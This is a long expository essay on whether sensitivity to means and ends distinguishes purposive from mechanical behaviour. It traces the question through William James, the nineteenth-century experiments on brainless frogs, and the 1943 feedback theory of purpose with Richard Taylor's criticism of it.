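# Telling purposive from mechanical action: is sensitivity to means and ends a sound test of intelligence?

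## What it means to act for the sake of a later effect

A teleological explanation accounts for an event by its end, a later state that the event serves, as in "He opened the window to cool the room." A mechanical explanation cites only earlier causes, such as the nerve signals that contracted his muscles, and the structure of the thing that moves. For well over a century, psychologists, biologists and engineers have tried to tell from behaviour when a teleological explanation is justified. Many have relied on some form of the means-end test. To determine whether a system does something because it leads to a certain end, they check whether the system would act differently if the act no longer led to that end.

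In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist and philosopher William James illustrated the idea by comparing iron filings with Romeo. The filings fly to a magnet and stick to it, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card and never travel round its edge. Romeo goes to Juliet just as directly when nothing is in the way, but if a wall separates them, he soon climbs it or finds a way round. With Romeo, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely". He drew the same contrast between air bubbles, which rise through water and stay trapped beneath an upturned jar, and a frog, which in the same position swims back down and explores until it comes out under the rim.

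When nothing is in the way, Romeo moves toward Juliet much as the filings move toward the magnet. They differ in what they would do if the path were blocked, a counterfactual that the wall and the card test. James concluded that "the pursuance of future ends and the choice of means for their attainment" are "the mark and criterion of the presence of mentality". He did not think a useful result was enough, since plant growth and digestion benefit the organism, yet most people suppose that automatic mechanism produces them. He observed that physiologists did not assert intelligence until they had seen the useful result persist after a change in the machinery.

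Explanation by ends is far older than psychology. Plato attributed the order of living things to a divine craftsman. Aristotle located their ends within the living things themselves, holding that an embryo develops towards its adult form through its own principle of change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), the physician Galen applied this thinking to anatomy, explaining each organ by what it does for the whole body, and his view dominated medicine until the seventeenth century. Aristotle's term for such an end is translated as "final cause". The philosopher David L. Thompson, in *Teleological, Causal and Evolutionary Explanation*, considers the translation unfortunate, because the Greek word *aitia* covers anything that answers a "why" question, and Aristotle need not have meant that an end pushes or pulls anything.

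The natural philosophers of the seventeenth century largely excluded purposes from science. Many still believed in divine purposes, but they explained nature by physical causes, with remarkable success. Robert Boyle, however, held that mechanical and teleological explanations of living things were compatible. Kant later argued that people cannot help seeing organisms as purposive, but that this purposiveness is only apparent and comes from the limits of human understanding. Darwin then explained, without invoking a designer, how organisms come to suit their surroundings so well, and his contemporaries disagreed about whether he had removed teleology from biology or revived it.

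### How a later effect can explain an earlier act

Much of the distrust comes from a puzzle about time. A cause comes before its effect, yet a teleological explanation seems to account for an event by something that follows it. As Garson points out in *Function and Teleology*, a kidney must be in the body before it can filter blood, so how can the filtering explain why the kidney is there? The puzzle is worse when the action fails. If Romeo climbs a wall for a kiss but falls off, there is no kiss to have caused the climb. Some scientists have rejected teleology outright because they took it for the belief that "future events are active agents in their own realization", a phrase from the philosopher Ernest Nagel quoted in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*.

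When a person goes running today for the sake of good health next year, the cause is their present thought of that health and their wish for it, not the future health itself. James relied on the same idea when he wrote that the thought of the end, together with the circumstances, determines what an intelligent agent does. This explanation can't apply to kidneys, which have no thoughts or wishes, and applying it to animals assumes the mental life that the test was supposed to reveal.

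Charles Taylor, in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), and Larry Wright, in a 1976 book, explained acting for the sake of a later effect without relying on thoughts. According to Koons's *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation* (1998), they agree that an act occurs for the sake of an end when it tends to bring the end about and occurs because it has that tendency. Acts of that kind have the tendency even before the act occurs. Thompson's example is the antibodies in his own blood. It was already true, before his body made them, that such antibodies tend to protect against flu, so this fact can help to explain their presence without any influence from the future. The tendency alone is not enough, since rainstorms tend to flood Thompson's basement, but nobody supposes that it rains for that reason.

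Wright gave one formula for goal-directed behaviour and a sister formula for functions, which Trusted (1987), in *Teleological Explanations*, sets together:

| What the formula defines | The effect | The "because" |
|---|---|---|
| S does B for the sake of G | B tends to bring about G | B occurs because it tends to bring about G |
| The function of X is Z | Z is a consequence of X's being there | X is there because it does Z |

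The formula for behaviour concerns something that a creature does, and the formula for functions concerns the presence of a thing. A stag's antlers have a function, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is. Even when a behaviour has both a goal and a function, the two may differ. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses Wright's example of freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. Wright took their goal to be steady light, as an experimenter can show by using artificial lamps, and the function of the movement to be a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha points out that the benefit is more likely to be escape from predators, but accepts that selection can favour a response to light because of something that merely accompanies light.

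Taken literally, the account sets a standard that no real animal could meet. Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, restated Taylor's idea in terms of a conditional property: the animal is so placed and so built that if it does A, it will soon reach G. An animal with eating as its goal should then kill when killing leads to eating, and climb when climbing does. But if an experimenter decided to feed it only after it lay down and stood up three times in quick succession, no animal would do that out of the blue, however hungry it was. Bennett therefore amended the rule so that the animal does A when it has the information that A leads to G. In a means-end test, then, an experimenter who changes what an act leads to must also give the system some way of finding out.

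Critics have also found Wright's formulas too broad. Ice in a rock crevice keeps the crevice open, and is there partly because it does so, but keeping crevices open is hardly its function. Koons uses this case and reports the reply that a true function must also contribute to its owner's welfare, which rules out ice because ice has no welfare. According to *Wright on teleological descriptions of goal-directed behavior* (1983), impossible goals show that the formulas are also too narrow. A person may search for a fountain of eternal youth, though the search has no tendency to find one. For creatures with beliefs, at least, what an act seems likely to achieve may matter more than what it actually tends to achieve.

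### Present workings and past history

The "because" in these formulas can refer to a process in the thing that acts or to the reasons of the people who made it. A man in a stuffy room opens the window because he expects this to cool the room, so his action depends on what he expects at that moment. A greenhouse vent that opens when a cylinder of wax warms and expands is also there because opening it cools the greenhouse, but that was the reason its designers and installers had for putting it there. The wax would expand and open the vent whether or not the air outside was cooler.

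Natural selection and learning supply histories too. Thompson's immune system makes antibodies because, over hundreds of millions of years, only organisms that responded to viruses in that way survived, and a person's habit may persist because it once helped. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued that Wright's formula makes sense only if read historically, so that the present instance occurs because past instances had the effect. Wright rejected this change. Koons sides with him, arguing that a general tendency belongs to no particular date and can help explain present conditions. He also objects that if only the past counted, a useful new organ would have no function when it first appeared, and the sightless eyes of cave fish would still be for seeing.

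This dispute affects how to read a means-end test, because an experimenter can change what an act leads to now but not the act's history. If the act depends on its effect only through selection among ancestors, the individual will carry on as before when the effect disappears, and any change will come only in its descendants. If it depends on its effect through how the individual works now, the act should change, though when learning is involved this should happen after some experience of the new result. A creature can therefore fail the test even though its behaviour has a function by Wright's standard.

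### One act, two explanations

A mechanical explanation of the man at the window need not compete with the teleological one. Malcolm's *The Conceivability of Mechanism* describes a neurophysiological theory that would let us deduce each movement from the organism's structure and state. Such a theory could account for a man's walk across a room without any reference to whether he meant to open a window. Even if every statement in the theory were true, it would leave out what this walk has in common with the different movements he would have made if the window had stuck.

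Taylor defended much the same position against the physiologist Denis Noble, who objected in 1967 that Taylor's teleology seemed to require differences in behaviour with no corresponding difference in the nervous system. Noble (2022) recalls in *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour* that Taylor said it need not. Each piece of behaviour may have its own nervous event, and yet the series of behaviours may show an order that explains the behaviour while the series of nervous events does not. A man who pushes up a sash, turns a key or props open a door uses different muscles each time, but all the movements let in cool air. Noble countered that the validity of teleological explanation then becomes a conceptual issue and not an empirical one. This seems too strong, because if Bennett is right that a single mechanical rule covering the same cases would displace the teleological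 one, whether such a rule exists is still an empirical question.

### Plasticity, persistence and three tests

Nagel identified two marks of goal-directed behaviour, plasticity and persistence, which Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* illustrates with the water in mammalian blood. A system is plastic if it can reach the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent if it still reaches that outcome by compensating for disturbances. Blood stays at about 90 per cent water because, when the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys adjust how fast they remove water and the muscles adjust how fast they release it, by enough to restore the level. Engineers get a similar result with negative feedback, in which the distance from a target drives a correction that reduces it. But a pendulum in gusts of wind also returns to rest from any side, and Bedau concludes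 that plasticity and persistence cannot by themselves distinguish goal-directed systems from merely stable ones.

The means-end test goes further, because the experimenter interferes with the connection between the act and the end, or with the end itself. In a blocked-route test, such as Romeo's wall, the experimenter closes the usual way to the end and checks whether the system takes another. For example, when the man in the stuffy room finds the window painted shut, he opens the door to a cool hallway instead.

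In the reversed-effect test, the act is still possible but now produces a different or opposite result. For example, by noon the air outside is hotter than the air in the room. If the man opens windows to cool the room, he will leave this one shut, or close it again once he feels the heat. In the changed-value test, the act still produces the same result, but that result is now worthless or harmful. The man has caught a chill and wants the room warm, so he stays in his chair, although opening the window would still cool the room.

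The greenhouse vent does badly on every criterion. When it jams, nothing else opens in its place. It lets in hot air at noon, and it keeps opening after the gardener has filled the greenhouse with plants that need the heat.

A creature with several fixed responses, one of which follows when another fails, might get past a blocked route without any sensitivity to what the responses achieve. It would have more trouble if an act's effect were reversed, because the old act would still be available and habit would favour it. Changing the value of the outcome tests sensitivity to the end more than to the means. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson, whose criteria Okasha discusses, calls an animal's action goal-directed only if it is sensitive both to the outcome's current value and to the causal link between action and outcome. Okasha thinks the causal requirement is too strict, because an animal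 might act from something like belief and desire without being able to learn new patterns of cause and effect.

### Purpose, intelligence and consciousness

James's word "mentality" covers purpose, intelligence and consciousness, which can occur separately. An act has a purpose, in Taylor and Wright's sense, when it occurs because of what it tends to bring about. Intelligence comes in degrees, and depends on how wide a range of obstacles an agent can get around and how good it is at finding new means. Consciousness is having experiences, such as Romeo's longing or the discomfort of the man in the stuffy room. A simple machine might have a purpose in Taylor and Wright's sense with very little intelligence, and the definitions of purpose and intelligence don't refer to experience.

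Writers have used the test for all of these. James noted that psychologists applied it both to the intelligence of lower mammals and to the consciousness of nerve centres in reptiles. Biologists and philosophers such as Mayr and Nagel wanted an account of goal-directedness broad enough to include an insect's flight towards light. Okasha points out that students of animal cognition use "goal-directed" much more narrowly, for behaviour that stems from a mental representation of the goal, and that they offer the insect as a contrast.

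James himself was wary about consciousness. He compared an eyelid shutting on a cinder, hands shooting out to break a fall, and a person running for a departing train. The eyelid closes involuntarily, the runner acts on a conscious decision, and the movement of the hands is somewhere in between. All three movements suit their ends, so an onlooker who could not perceive the consciousness might be unable to tell which of them it accompanied. James reported that such facts had led theorists to opposite conclusions. Some supposed that a feeling of which people are unaware guides even the lowest reflexes. Others held that consciousness contributes nothing to the fitness of even voluntary acts. Garson quotes the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who wrote in 1906 that purpose in a reflex was no longer evidence of a "psychical" process, since on Darwin's theory every reflex must have a purpose.

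## The frog without a brain that wipes away acid

In 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published experiments in which headless frogs appeared to pass a blocked-route test. *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein, 2016) describes the procedure as later textbooks taught it. The experimenter destroys the frog's brain with a needle (pithing), hangs the animal from a hook and touches its thigh with paper dipped in acetic acid. The frog wipes the acid away with a foot. The experimenter rinses the frog, waits five minutes, cuts off that foot and applies the acid again. The frog then typically wipes with a different foot or rubs its thigh against a nearby surface.

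The frog doesn't always switch feet. James wrote that it will "often" use the other foot, and that in many frogs the stump first makes useless movements, then there is a pause, "as if for deliberation", before the opposite foot passes quickly to the spot. Sometimes the stump goes on moving through the air instead. The English critic and philosopher G. H. Lewes, who repeated the experiment many times, saw some frogs bend the body so that the burnt spot rubbed against the flank. Others found no solution and stayed restless. When Lewes rubbed the free foot of one of these frogs on its irritated leg, some way from the acid, the frog then moved the foot to the right place by itself. These descriptions include no counts, so they don't give a success rate.

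### What "brainless" meant

Early reports often called a frog "decapitated" without specifying how much of the brain had gone. That matters a great deal, because each part that remains adds to what the animal can do. James sorted the results by where the experimenter made the cut:

| What remains | What the frog can do |
|---|---|
| Spinal cord only | Wipes off acid, but cannot breathe, crawl or turn over |
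| Cord, medulla oblongata and cerebellum | Also breathes, swallows, crawls, turns over from its back, and jumps and swims weakly |
| These and the optic lobes | Also moves normally on land and in water, and croaks when pinched |
| Everything except the cerebral hemispheres | Also steers round obstacles by sight, but hardly ever moves unprompted |

The change of foot occurs even in the first row. William Rutherford reported in 1871 that frogs still change feet after a cut below the medulla, the lowest part of the brain. Klein infers that the result was replicated from the fact that standard textbooks adopted it.

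The most striking performances, which Friedrich Goltz published in 1869, came from frogs with much more of the brain left. Klein considers Goltz perhaps the most skilful experimenter in the dispute. One frog swam up under an inverted jar, went down again and came out beneath the rim. Another, when Goltz irritated its hind legs, hopped around a barrier towards a window, and found a different path when he moved the barrier. A third, with one leg sewn up, used unusual movements to turn over from its back. According to James, the frog that escaped from the jar had lost only its hemispheres. A frog with only a spinal cord could not have swum to the jar, so these cases are evidence about the lower brain, and we learn much about the cord only from the wiping.

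Goltz also found a limit to the brainless frog's adaptability. In slowly heated water an intact frog tries to escape, but a brainless one stays where it is, although acid on its skin still produces a reflex. Lewes seems to have replied that the slow heating dulled only the sense of temperature. *Effects of Temperature on Reflex Action* counters that gradual warming is a very slight stimulus and acid a very strong one, and that the frog's response to chemicals also weakened late in the heating. Whichever explanation is right, the brainless frog responded to a sharp irritation at a particular place but not to a danger that increased gradually, so it was not acting to escape danger in general.

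Accounts of Goltz's conclusions differ. An entry in *Historical Bibliography* says he showed that a frog without its cerebrum has no memory, no intelligence and no will except after stimulation. James says Goltz ascribed intelligence to the optic lobes and cerebellum. Goltz himself asked whether most of these actions came from a "power of adaptation" in the central organs, in which case they would not be simple reflexes. This puts him somewhere between the two camps.

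### Mind in the cord, or machinery

Pflüger concluded that the spinal cord produces a consciousness of its own. He and Lewes reasoned, in James's summary, that if acid on the right knee set off the right leg as a trigger fires one barrel of a shotgun, cutting off the foot would leave the stump waving. The left leg would not move, just as the right trigger does not fire the left barrel when the right is empty. But if the leg originally moved in order to remove the acid, one would expect the frog to try something else when the first attempt failed. Lewes said he could not conceive of a machine "suddenly striking out new methods, when the old methods fail".

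Lewes compared the frog with a sleeping three-year-old boy whose left nostril Pflüger had tickled. The boy raised his left hand. When Pflüger gently held that arm down under a pillow, the boy moved his head aside and then rubbed the left nostril with his right hand, which he had never done while the left was free. Lewes thought that anyone who saw sensation and will in the waking child should see them in the sleeping one, and that anyone who saw them in the whole frog should see them in the headless one. Klein calls this the mechanist's dilemma. Lewes expected a frog without a brain to show any outward sign of mind one might choose, so one must credit both the whole frog and the brainless one with mind, or neither.

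Hermann Lotze, a philosopher and psychologist, gave the first mechanical reply. He suggested experience had trained the frog's nervous system before the operation, so what looked like choice was a complex, automatic habit. Klein regards this as discredited, because pithed frogs cope with positions they can hardly have met before. The biologist T. H. Huxley describes one such position in *Has a Frog a Soul* (1870). The experimenter draws the irritated leg up at a right angle to the body, and the other leg slowly rises until it can rub the place. Huxley said the spinal cord could thus "solve a problem which could not have been presented to it" in ordinary life.

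The example refutes Lotze only if training would have to store each movement separately. The frog might have learned a general way of bringing a foot to a point on its skin from a lifetime of moving its legs, or natural selection might have supplied one without practice. Either way, the spinal cord would now contain this general method, and Pflüger's question about it would remain unanswered.

Huxley accepted the experiments but rejected the inference. He compared the cord to a repeater, a watch that strikes the hour when someone presses a button, because a simple push releases complicated movements that combine towards an end. He also pointed to people with injured spinal cords, whose legs draw up when someone irritates the foot, though they feel nothing and can't control the movement. He therefore thought it safe to assume, without evidence to the contrary, that the frog's severed cord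 has no connection with any consciousness the frog may have. Lewes replied with the case of a patient of the surgeon John Hunter who, when asked whether he felt the prick that made his leg kick, said, "No: but you see my leg does." Lewes argued that the injury has cut the nervous system in two and that only the upper part can talk.

Pflüger had accepted the odd consequence that a kitten with a divided spinal cord has two souls. Huxley thought this was the only logical view for anyone who gave the frog a soul. To show where it led, he imagined sending the frog's head and trunk a hundred miles in opposite directions, with both still acting purposively. If the soul is in only one part, the other acts purposively without a soul, as the mechanists say it can. If the soul is in both, it either acts across two hundred miles or divides, and Huxley could not see how such a soul would differ from matter.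 He called the question of whether the frog was conscious "a totally insoluble problem".

By 1874 Huxley was arguing that consciousness has no more influence on an animal's movements than a steam whistle has on its locomotive. Even then he admitted that logic could not make someone give up the belief that the spinal cord has a separate consciousness. In a passage Klein quotes, James wrote that one can "level up" from the conscious brain to the cord or "level down" from the unconscious cord to the brain, and that such arguments "can eat each other up to all eternity".

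In his opening chapter, James declined to say whether Pflüger, Lewes and Goltz had reasoned correctly. He cited them to show that psychologists already treated the choice of means for an end as the mark of mind. Lotze's reply fits this reading, since he tried to explain the frog's choice away, as if a real choice would have settled the matter. But Huxley rejected the criterion itself, since he granted that the movements were purposive and denied that this showed any mind. James's own description of the frog is also in tension with his criterion, because a chapter later he compared the cord's wiping movements, for their regularity, to a jumping-jack on a string.

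The dispute ended without a decisive experiment. Klein argues that physiologists came to agree with Huxley because research that looked for reflexes kept producing results. By 1911 the Harvard physiologist W. B. Cannon was giving students directions for Pflüger's experiment and telling them, in a few lines, that purposive movements need not be intended. He said the frog's movements were probably automatic repetitions of what the intact animal had learned. Lotze had already given this explanation, and Cannon offered no new evidence for it.

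### How a spinal cord can aim

Later physiologists studied the wiping reflex to learn how movement is controlled. A frog with only its spinal cord can wipe almost any point on its body and legs, and how it wipes depends on where the irritant is. In 1980 Fukson, Berkinblit and Feldman reported that such a frog also adjusts its wipe to the position of its limbs. A fixed link between a patch of skin and a set of muscles would not be enough for this, because the patch can move relative to the body, and a movement that reaches it in one posture will miss it in another.

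In outline, a circuit can do this by combining two kinds of signal. Nerve fibres from different patches of skin enter the cord along separate paths, so the active fibres indicate which patch is burning. Other fibres, from muscles and joints, signal how far each limb is bent. If cells in the cord receive both kinds of signal, the same burn can produce one pattern of muscle contraction when the limb is straight and another when it is bent. Many combinations of hip, knee and ankle angles will put the foot on the same spot, and the circuit has to produce only one of them.

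The change of foot might need even less. The acid may first excite the circuit for the nearer leg, with the excitation building up and spreading across the cord for as long as the burning lasts. Normally the first leg would wipe the acid off before the excitation spread far. With the foot gone, the burning would continue until the excitation reached the circuit for the other leg and that leg moved. This conjecture would explain the pause James described. It would also explain why some frogs never switch legs, if the excitation sometimes fails to reach the second circuit. A mechanism with thresholds responds differently when its excitability differs, as it surely does from one injured frog to another, so Lewes was wrong to think that a mechanism would respond the same way every time.

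### The three tests

The spinal frog often passes the blocked-route test, the only one of the three that experimenters in the nineteenth-century dispute clearly ran. For a reversed-effect test, an experimenter could tie a thread from the wiping foot to a dropper, so that each wipe released more acid onto the thigh. A frog that wiped because wiping removes acid should, after some experience, wipe less or do something else. If the circuit works as conjectured above, the frog would wipe harder as the burning got worse. The test would be fair only if a spinal cord can learn, and there was some evidence that it can. Freusberg, a contemporary of Goltz, found that the leg movements of animals with cut spinal cords became more delicate with practice, although the improvement soon faded.

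A changed-value test is harder to design, because the burning both starts the wiping and makes removing the acid worthwhile. If the experimenter takes the burning away, the frog will stop wiping whether the movement is purposive or a simple reflex. The nearest evidence concerns a different reflex, the male frog's clasp. James reports that in the breeding season, the part of the cord that governs the arms will make them clasp a finger and hang on for a considerable time, even with most of the rest of the animal cut away. The grip continues even though holding a finger does nothing for reproduction. By contrast, a male that has lost only its hemispheres waits for a female of its own species. In this reflex, at least, the cord alone shows no sensitivity to whether the act can serve its end.

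If changing the means were enough to show intelligence, the frog's spinal cord would have some. One could accept that in a modest sense, since the cord does deal with new postures and a missing foot, but its range is tiny. The switch of feet that impressed Pflüger and Lewes could come from a stimulus-response rule, which links a physical input to a physical movement without referring to what the movement achieves. The rule could be to move the near leg while this patch of skin burns, and to move the other if the burning continues. Passing one blocked-route test is therefore not enough to show that an animal represents an end or chooses between ways of reaching it. The adjustment for limb position is more impressive than the switch of feet, because it covers many arrangements of the body with one method. Neither shows whether the frog, or its spinal cord, feels the acid.

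## The target-seeking torpedo and the feedback definition of purpose

W. B. Cannon, who told his Harvard students in 1911 that purposive movements need not be intended, later worked with Arturo Rosenblueth, a younger physiologist from Mexico. During the Second World War, Rosenblueth joined the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow in defending purpose as a scientific idea. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) argued that an observer can recognise purpose in the outward behaviour of a person, a cat or a torpedo that steers itself to its target.

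### From anti-aircraft guns to a theory of purpose

In September 1940, at the height of the German air raids on Britain, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, to offer his services. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003) recounts how he spent much of the next few years on a device to help gunners on the ground hit aeroplanes. Planes now flew so fast that a gunner had to aim at where the plane would be when the shell arrived. The simplest way to predict this is to extend the plane's course in a straight line, but a pilot under fire will swerve.

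According to Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948), a combat pilot can't swerve freely. Too sharp a turn would knock him unconscious or break up the plane, the controls take a little time to act, and under the strain of combat he tends to do what he was trained to do. Wiener and Bigelow therefore hoped to predict a plane's path from the path it had already flown. People flew the planes and usually pointed the guns, so the two men needed a mathematical description of how people steer and aim.

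They concluded that people do it largely by feedback. Wiener wrote that hardly anyone knows which muscles they use to pick up a pencil. They decide only to pick it up, and the movement then proceeds so that the amount by which the pencil is "not yet picked up" gets smaller at each stage. The nervous system therefore needs continual information, from the eyes or from the muscles and joints, about how much remains to be done. Syphilis of the spinal cord can destroy the sense of where one's limbs are, and patients without that sense can't pick up the pencil unless sight or something else replaces it.

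The predictor never became a weapon. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, calls the project unsuccessful, and Wiener reports that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify building special apparatus to predict curved flight. Feedback was already an old invention. *The Engineering of Purpose* traces it back to a water clock in Alexandria in the third century BC, whose float kept the water level constant, and to the governor that James Watt invented in 1788 to keep a steam engine at a steady speed. Rosenblueth and his co-authors added the proposal that purpose, in one strict sense, consists of this kind of feedback.

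### The classification of 1943

Rosenblueth and colleagues examine only a thing's output, meaning any change it produces in its surroundings, and how that output depends on its input, meaning any outside event that modifies it. They call this method behaviouristic and contrast it with a "functional" method, which examines the thing's internal structure. They define behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. Since that covers almost everything, they divide behaviour using a series of questions, asking each one only about the cases that got a "yes" to the one before.

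| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for what it does? | Active | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
| Is the behaviour directed to a goal? | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo | Purposeless: a roulette wheel, a clock |
| Do signals from the goal adjust the behaviour while it is under way? | Feedback, or "teleological": a hand carrying a glass of water to the mouth | Non-feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
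| Does the object aim at where its goal is going to be? | Predictive: a cat chasing a mouse | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

Predictive behaviour divides into orders, according to how many paths the object must foresee. A cat running to where the mouse will be makes a first-order prediction, because it foresees only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both target and stone. Shooting with a bow or a sling takes prediction of a still higher order. The senses limit what an animal can predict. A bloodhound trails its quarry without predicting anything, because smell indicates roughly how far away the source is but not where it is heading. Rosenblueth and colleagues think the nervous system also limits prediction, and suggest that one difference between humans and other mammals may be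 the order of prediction each can reach.

Most of the later argument was about the second question. They define an act as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. For the torpedo, that condition would be hitting the ship.

A clock fails this condition although someone made it for a purpose. Its movement is orderly but doesn't lead to a final state, since the hands pass twelve just as they pass every other hour. If someone holds the hands back for ten minutes, the clock runs ten minutes late from then on. The purpose of telling the time belongs to the people who use the clock. A gun, similarly, works the same way whether a soldier fires it at a target or at random. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves the phrase "intrinsically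 purposeful" for machines such as the torpedo, which pursue a target as part of how they work.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" admits that the phrase "may be interpreted" in its definition of purpose is vague, and it defends the idea of purpose by appealing to experience. When we decide to drink, we choose to bring the glass to the mouth, and the right muscles contract without our choosing them. A physiologist who stimulates the motor area of the brain with a current produces a movement but not a purpose, and the paper gives this as the reason experiments had explained so little about voluntary action. This argument is odd in a paper that proposes to study only inputs and outputs, because people don't learn what they have decided by observing their own output.

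"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but then describes a class of purposeful behaviour without it. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests a way to reconcile these statements. The snake needs a signal from the frog to begin its strike, but the strike is too quick for any later signal to alter it, whereas the torpedo keeps receiving signals until it hits.

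Rosenblueth and colleagues call only feedback-guided behaviour like the torpedo's "teleological". They thought scientists had rejected teleology chiefly because it seemed to require later events to cause earlier ones, and had thrown out purpose along with it. Feedback avoids this problem because the torpedo's rudder responds to the angle between its present course and the sound of the ship. Such a machine can be as deterministic as a clock. The restriction also makes "teleological" more exact than "purposeful", which depends on an observer's interpretation. Engineers already knew how to measure and design control by the remaining error.

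### A loop that settles and a loop that swings

Suppose the torpedo is pointing 16 degrees to the right of its target, and that at each step its steering removes a fraction k of whatever error it finds. Then

new error = (1 − k) × old error.

With k = 0.5, the error halves at each step, from 16 degrees to 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the torpedo comes smoothly on to its target. With k = 2.5, each step multiplies the error by −1.5, so the torpedo swings past the target to 24 degrees left, then 36 right, then 54 left. Each correction is in the right direction but so large that it leaves a bigger error than the one before.

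If k is 1, a single step removes the whole error. If k is between 1 and 2, the torpedo overshoots, but by less each time. With k = 1.5, for example, an error of 16 becomes −8, then 4, then −2. At k = 2 the error alternates between 16 and −16 forever, and above 2 it grows with each swing. Overshooting depends on delay as well as on the strength of the correction. The torpedo measures its error, makes the whole turn, and only then measures again. If it had measured again partway through the turn, it could have stopped turning in time.

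Wiener describes the same fault in the steering engines of ships. Under certain conditions of delay, feedback that is "too brusque" makes the rudder overshoot, the next correction makes it overshoot further the other way, and the mechanism oscillates wildly, which engineers call hunting. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe the fault as a change in the sign of the feedback. Negative feedback opposes the error, but a late correction can arrive when the machine has swung to the other side and push it further out, so at that rate of swinging the feedback has become positive.

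If people steer their hands by feedback, some of them should overshoot their target and oscillate uncontrollably. Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether any disorder had this effect on patients trying to pick up something like a pencil. He answered at once that there was one. Physicians called it purpose tremor and often found it after injury to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Such a patient shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but when he is asked to carry a glass of water from the table to his mouth, the glass swings more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills.

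Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. Wiener called the match "a most significant confirmation" of their hypothesis about at least some voluntary activity. The match was a good sign, because two men without medical training had worked out from engineering what kind of symptom to ask about. But the resemblance is in the shape of a movement, and other defects might produce the same shape. The patient is also a problem for anyone who equates having a purpose with having a working feedback loop, because he is trying to drink as much as anyone else would be, even though his corrections are failing. The definition can allow for this, since it requires behaviour to be directed to a final condition but not to reach it. However, an observer who saw only the spilt water might not guess what the final condition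 was.

### Richard Taylor's objection

The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* printed a criticism, a reply and a rejoinder together. The critic was the American philosopher Richard Taylor (not Charles Taylor, who wrote *The Explanation of Behaviour*). His *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) examined the definitions one at a time and argued that they were far too broad. If behaviour is any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, then an object that stays still while others move around it is behaving. The definition of a goal depends on the word "correlation", which the essay he was criticising uses once and does not explain. In the ordinary sense of the word, two things are correlated if they stand in any mutual relation at all.

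Nahas reports two of Taylor's counterexamples to the definition. In the first, a clock happens to break down at midnight on the first of January. It has reached a final condition that has a definite correlation in time with another event, the start of the year, so by the definition it seems the clock was behaving purposefully all along. In the second, someone puts a weight in a roulette wheel so that it tends to stop at a certain number. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" had offered the wheel as an example of a machine designed for purposelessness, but by its definition the weight would give the wheel a purpose.

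Rosenblueth and Wiener began their reply, *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, by remarking that Taylor seemed to "emphatically object" to nearly everything in their paper. According to Nahas, they accepted the weighted wheel as purposeful. They revised the classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, in which the object supplies no energy of its own, and put the wheel there with the compass needle. They also insisted that purpose must be "recognizable from the nature of the act", not from studying or speculating about the acting object's structure.

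*The Engineering of Purpose* quotes a passage about a car that follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. The question it raises is what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being was driving it or suitable mechanical sense organs and controls were guiding it. The man has the same evidence in either case, and the same reason to get out of the way.

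In his rejoinder, Taylor conceded that the reply had removed some of the difficulties and that he should have said what he himself meant by purpose. He now explained it by desire and belief. A purposive agent wants something, and acts as it does because it believes this will bring it about. He used "belief" so broadly that a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor also noted that an agent need not watch its own behaviour to find out its purpose, and he still doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

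Taylor was right about the definition. Nearly every process ends in some state related to something else, so "final condition" and "correlation" exclude very little, and "may be interpreted" leaves the rest to the observer. But the New Year clock is a weaker counterexample than it looks. Rózsahegyi (1969), in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, a Hungarian study of the cybernetic idea of an inner purpose, observes that the hour at which a clock stops does not affect how it ran beforehand. An observer can establish this without opening the case. If someone moves the hands or changes the date of the breakdown, nothing in the clock's behaviour brings the two back together.

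The weighted wheel passes the same test, because it returns to its number from wherever one pushes it. Rosenblueth and Wiener accepted it as purposeful, which kept their method consistent but removed most of what had made the word interesting. Their definition also covers the pendulum that Bedau used to show that a merely stable system can look goal-directed, and it left later writers to work out whether a thermostat differs from a marble in a bowl. Their narrower notion of control by a signalled error was easier to defend than their general one.

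Their argument about the car is stronger than Taylor's, as long as the chase goes normally. If the driver's steering is good evidence of a purpose, the same steering is some evidence of one in a machine, and Taylor can't dismiss it merely because the machine is made of metal. His own account fits people well, but it gives an observer no way to decide whether an animal or a machine has the desire and belief it requires. And if a man can believe that a chair will hold him without ever thinking about it, Taylor has to explain why a torpedo that relies on its rudder has no belief about the rudder.

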